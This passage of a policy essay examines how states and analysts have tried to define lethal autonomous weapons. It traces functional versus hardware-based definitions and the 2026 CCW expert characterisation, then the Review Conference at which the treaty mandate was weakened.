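Several of the definitions also miss machines that can select and attack targets only when connected to one another. UNIDIR gives the example of a swarm of very small drones, each of which might count as automatic under the French definition, although the swarm behaves in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. Under the US definition, several semi-autonomous weapons acting together might take over a decision that the commander believes she is still making. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a British-funded research project in which one drone would identify a target and pass it to a smaller one.

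Scharre, like Spazian and colleagues, takes the whole *weapon system* as the unit of analysis. This includes a sensor that finds targets, a person or machine that decides whether to engage them, and a munition, even if these are on different vehicles. The weapon system for the AMRAAM missile, for example, also includes the aircraft, its radar and the pilot.

But a system defined broadly enough will always include a person who decided something. Israel told the expert group in 2018 that humans are always the ones who decide, and that LAWS should not be regarded as "deciding" anything. On that view, the person is the one who decides, whether they knew of a particular radar or only suspected that there might be one somewhere.

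### An attempt at a neutral definition

Taddeo and Blanchard blame part of the disagreement on conceptual confusion. France, for instance, equates autonomy with a lack of human control, although a machine can work without help while a person supervises it. Taddeo and Blanchard also criticise the American and ICRC definitions for leaving out the capacity to learn, which makes a weapon harder to predict. Only France and China mentioned this capacity.

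Their own definition is meant to be neutral about which weapons are acceptable. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal state to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. In a neural network, the internal state would include the weights on its connections. The weapon may also be able to change the rules governing these changes, which amounts to learning. Its purpose must be to exert physical force, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack" a target unaided. The definition leaves out human control because that is a feature of how people use the weapon.

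The definition excludes landmines because they only react to a trigger. A homing missile adjusts its course to a moving target and attacks unaided, so it seems to qualify because of the "or" in the definition, even if a pilot chose the target. Elsewhere Taddeo and Blanchard write of a system whose selecting *and* attacking functions are autonomous, which might not describe such a missile. The choice between "and" and "or" could therefore decide whether a large share of the world's guided missiles are autonomous weapons. It is difficult to make that choice without first considering which weapons the definition is meant to cover.

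### Precision, coverage and agreement

People who say that nobody can define autonomous weapons may mean that a precise definition is impossible, that no definition covers the right weapons, or that states will never agree on one.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that a precise definition is impossible. The Dutch condition that nobody can stop the attack is fairly precise, since an inspector could check whether a weapon accepts an order to abort. Negotiators could also agree that choosing a type of target doesn't count as selecting a target, and set a maximum time and area for the search. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but they would settle most cases.

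There is better evidence that the existing definitions cover the wrong weapons. The French and British definitions leave out everything in service. The American and ICRC ones include the Phalanx, a naval gun that hardly anyone wants to ban, and the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun. The sentry gun has a mode in which it can fire at people without supervision, although its manufacturer says that all its customers require human approval. In their most automatic modes, both guns select and attack targets by themselves. The important differences are that the sentry gun shoots at people and that a ship at sea usually has fewer bystanders nearby.

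A definition that accounted for such differences might do better. In 2017 Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, and the Holy See proposed considering the weapon's surroundings, its predictability, and the degree and duration of supervision. These proposals are vague, but they suggest that the problem lies in relying on autonomy alone rather than in defining these weapons at all.

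The twelve definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected show that states had not agreed on one by 2020. UNIDIR had predicted that governments would favour definitions that served their interests, and consistent with this, the French and British definitions excluded every weapon those countries owned. Still, the disagreement has narrowed. In 2019 the expert group concluded that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target are among the essential characteristics of the weapons under discussion. States could accept this wording without deciding whether the person who launches a Harpy has selected its target.

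## What the functional view implies for regulation

### From functions to rules

Engineers can add autonomy to any weapon, so a treaty that describes objects is likely to cover some weapons that governments accept, become outdated quickly and be easy to evade. UNIDIR and SIPRI therefore wanted states to discuss tasks and what people must do, because rules about these need not change whenever the hardware does.

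Evasion is easiest to see with weapons that defend a place. UNIDIR imagined governments accepting autonomy in Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets, or in armed patrol robots confined to a marked no man's land. An offensive weapon could use the same hardware, so the owner would only have to change the conditions under which the machine may fire. Inspecting a patrol robot would therefore reveal little about what its owner will let it do later.

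The example counts against defining weapons by their hardware, but it also shows a problem with functional rules. The functional view recommends rules such as "This robot may fire only inside this strip of land." Other governments would have to take compliance with such a rule largely on trust, because the limit exists in software and orders.

Under the functional view, a treaty about objects could still work, provided it doesn't rely on hardware alone. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans a kind of object, a container that scatters small bombs, but its definition also refers to a function. It exempts a munition that holds fewer than ten bombs if each can detect and engage a single target and meets further conditions on weight and self-destruction. The exempt munitions are, in one respect, more autonomous than the banned ones.

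### Which question to settle first

UNIDIR's 2014 paper advised naming the worrying functions before defining any technology, and its 2017 primer turned that advice into a sequence of steps. UNIDIR thought the definitions based on technology, human role and task competed only because people took them up in the wrong order. It said governments should begin with the role they want humans to keep, for military, legal and ethical reasons. They can then identify the tasks in which autonomy would threaten that role, and only afterwards discuss which technical features to require or avoid.

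Suppose governments agreed that a person must judge, shortly before any attack, whether civilians are nearby. Long searches would then be the concern, because the person's judgment becomes outdated while the weapon is flying. A technical rule might limit the search to a few minutes or require a radio link for recalling the weapon. Negotiators who started with the technology would have no basis for choosing the time limit.

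UNIDIR wanted states to keep two categories apart by first describing the broad one and then picking out the applications that needed rules. A government could then admit that its naval guns are autonomous without admitting that they are illegal. This advice has a weakness, because a government that expects the broad category to become the scope of a ban has a strong reason to dispute that category from the start.

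Boulanin and Verbruggen made eight recommendations to the new expert group. They wanted delegates to drop LAWS as a general category, stop concentrating on "full" autonomy, and study how autonomy changes human control. They thought delegates should look beyond targeting to swarms and software that processes intelligence, and should use case studies of real weapons to test claims about law and ethics. They also suggested learning from the aircraft and car industries, which had already had to define and test autonomous systems, and taking care that weapons controls did not hold back civilian research.

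The eight recommendations are sensible advice about how to hold a discussion, but none of them proposes a rule, so a delegate who wanted to avoid a treaty could have followed them all for years. They also widen the agenda of a body in which any government can block a decision.

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Munich, drew a firmer conclusion in *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2020). He thought regulation was difficult partly because it needed new diplomatic language. Arms control had usually dealt with kinds of weapon, whereas autonomy concerns who or what performs which task, and when and where. Sauer wanted a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, with the amount depending on the circumstances. Under that approach, a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water could operate with less human involvement than a weapon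 searching a town. Better language can't remove the other obstacles he described, which were that armed forces find autonomy useful and governments had little interest in arms control of any kind.

### Scharre on why bans hold

In the arms control chapters of *Army of None*, Scharre thinks that whether a limit on a weapon survives a war depends mostly on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. He also emphasizes clarity. In the Second World War the European powers largely refrained from using poison gas on each other's armies, and "no gas" is a rule that everyone can understand. Rules about *how* to use a weapon did worse. Governments had agreed in the 1930s that submarines must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but the rule collapsed once the fighting began. Restraint in bombing cities collapsed too, partly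 because each side could mistake the other's errors for a change of policy.

Autonomous weapons look like poor candidates for a ban on this account. They are useful, many countries can build them, and an enemy usually can't tell from outside whether a person approved a shot. Scharre weighs four options:

- a ban on fully autonomous weapons
- a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people
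- non-binding "rules of the road" to keep machines from starting or escalating a conflict by accident
- a general principle about human judgment in war

Scharre sees more hope for the narrower ban, on weapons that target people, than for the full one. Such weapons are more repellent, and armies need them less, since the strongest military case for letting a machine decide is defense against missiles that arrive faster than a person can react. The general principle starts from the question of what humans ought to do in war even if machines could do everything, which is very close to UNIDIR's first step.

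If a ban holds because its lines are clear, governments that postpone the definition are postponing the most important part of the ban. A principle about human judgment is also the least clear of the four options, and on Scharre's reading of history it should be among the first to fail under pressure.

The cluster munitions treaty suggests that governments can start negotiating before they agree on a definition. In February 2007 a group of governments committed themselves to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", without having agreed which ones those were. They settled the definition by May 2008, at the end of the negotiations. Scharre and UNIDIR can therefore both be right, since Scharre's point is about the rule that soldiers eventually have to follow and UNIDIR's is about where to begin. But those governments were working outside the CCW, with a deadline,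 and none of them had a veto. In the CCW talks in Geneva, a government that dislikes the likely result can keep postponing it.

### Scope, vagueness and delay

A rule about functions still has to cover some weapons and leave out others. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, offered one way to set the scope, based on a process instead of a physical structure. The rule would cover weapons that apply force when their sensors register a match with a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that represents a target, such as a weight on a pressure plate or the radar signal of an approaching missile. This includes landmines, the Phalanx and the Harpy. It would be absurd to ban all of these, but it is more reasonable to regulate them together, because the rules can treat profiles differently and forbid those that represent people.

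The ICRC has taken this approach since 2021, when it proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the targets, location and duration of use for the rest. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) again asked for a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly". It also asked that the others be used only against military objectives "by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks. A bridge that becomes a target because an army is crossing it would not qualify. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to attach duties to the rest.

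Neither proposal needs a boundary between automated and autonomous machines, but some of the difficulty shifts to defining what it means to target humans "directly". The South Korean sentry gun targets humans directly. A weapon designed to attack tanks targets vehicles, but it will also kill their crews.

Critics of the functional approach also worry that vague duties let governments excuse their own weapons. For example, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate agrees that human control is important and adds that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. A duty that each government interprets for itself forbids nothing. This is a good argument for writing limits on time, area and target type into the rules, but a weaker one for returning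 to definitions of the weapon, since France and Britain adopted definitions so demanding that none of their own weapons met them.

Campaigners have long complained that waiting for a precise definition suits those who want no rules. By September 2025 many governments agreed that it was time to stop waiting. Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that its unfinished draft was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Earlier that year, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) had argued for patience because talk of "ban or bust" could hide points on which states already agreed.

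### The characterisation of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a report containing "elements of an instrument", including a description of LAWS. Diplomats call this description a characterisation, which commits them to less than a definition would. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and if no human operator has to intervene.

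This is largely a functional text. It specifies three tasks and a human role, and leaves out learning, mobility and all other hardware features. Before its adoption, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the group's understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. A government therefore can't escape the description by calling its weapon defensive, which was the concern UNIDIR had raised about identical hardware.

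The chair also addressed whether a commander who chooses a type of target has thereby selected the target. If people give the weapon a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects within it to engage, the definition still covers the weapon. The phrase "specific group of targets" refers only to a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. On this reading, the definition covers the Harpy, because its user chooses radars in general. It would now also cover UNIDIR's most alarming example, because "all military aged men" is not a specific group.

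It remains unclear whether the description covers the British Brimstone missile. The missile seems to fit when its operator sends it to search an area for armoured vehicles, but apparently not when the operator aims it at a tank column already located. Yet the whole description is supposed to depend on capability, and the missile can search an area in both cases. Part of the text concerns the machine and part concerns a particular attack, so a weapon can meet one part but not the other.

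States also disagreed about the word "lethal". In 2025 Singapore wanted it to mean "designed to kill", and Israel, South Korea and the United States also favoured narrow readings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*. Norway objected that this would limit LAWS to weapons against people, although the laws of war protect much else. The expert group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) did not mention death in its main sentence and added that a system could still qualify if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. At the last session, according to another United Nations transcript, one delegate pointed out that "lethal" has no basis in the laws of war but supported keeping the compromise.

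The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, but the chair's explanation softens this, since any system capable of causing it counts, however its owner uses the system. The Phalanx normally shoots at missiles, but it could presumably shoot down a piloted aircraft, so it would seem to be covered. Lethality is an effect, not a task, and states could have avoided much of this quarrel by taking SIPRI's advice to drop the label "lethal".

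The new text is narrower than the group's 2019 conclusions in one respect. It refers to identifying, selecting *and* engaging a target, whereas the conclusions referred to identifying, selecting *or* engaging one. Software that finds and ranks targets for a person to shoot at is therefore not covered, unless it counts as a component of a larger system.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the phrase "operating together" with earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. The earlier wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording may well include it. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same, but Sari doubts this. He has a point about networks, where the sensor that spots a target,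 the software that checks it and the launcher that fires may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the parts of the weapon in advance. Governments might have to conduct legal reviews of intelligence systems that are not weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended that.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Support for a treaty was broad by then. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a United Nations resolution on the subject. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots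 issued a press release titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank in closed meetings at the end of the week. On Thursday evening the main parts of Peru's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

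The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They left its legal force open, and the expert group is to make a recommendation on that, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, presented this as the launch of work on an international instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

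In November, the main obstacle was political will. The disputed words, "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions", concern whether to have binding rules, not which weapons the rules would cover. In September, Russia had welcomed the experts' report but told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, so a better definition would hardly have changed its vote. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on talk in the corridors, but Thöni confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The evidence against the United States is weaker. Løvold blames it for helping to weaken the text, and AFP describes it as reluctant to be constrained, but the objections reported from the last night are Russian.

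The experts' agreement on a description of LAWS may not have settled the problem of definition. In October 2025, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the meaning of LAWS among the main disagreements and thought the experts might well fail to reach consensus. They reached it within a year, but the description is not binding. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the description was without prejudice to later views and that the text created no new obligations. In the same speech, it opposed any step towards a binding treaty. A government gives up little by accepting a broad description on those terms. Once a prohibition depends on the same words, governments will have more reason to dispute the meaning of "capable" and "operating together".

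UNIDIR's advice to separate the description from the rules has held up fairly well. The separation probably made agreement possible, although it put off the hardest bargaining. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had changed the text fundamentally at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks. Austria and Human Rights Watch both still considered it good enough to negotiate from. Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states may keep under regulation. UNIDIR placed this step after the broad description in 2017, and the same governments will have to take it by consensus.
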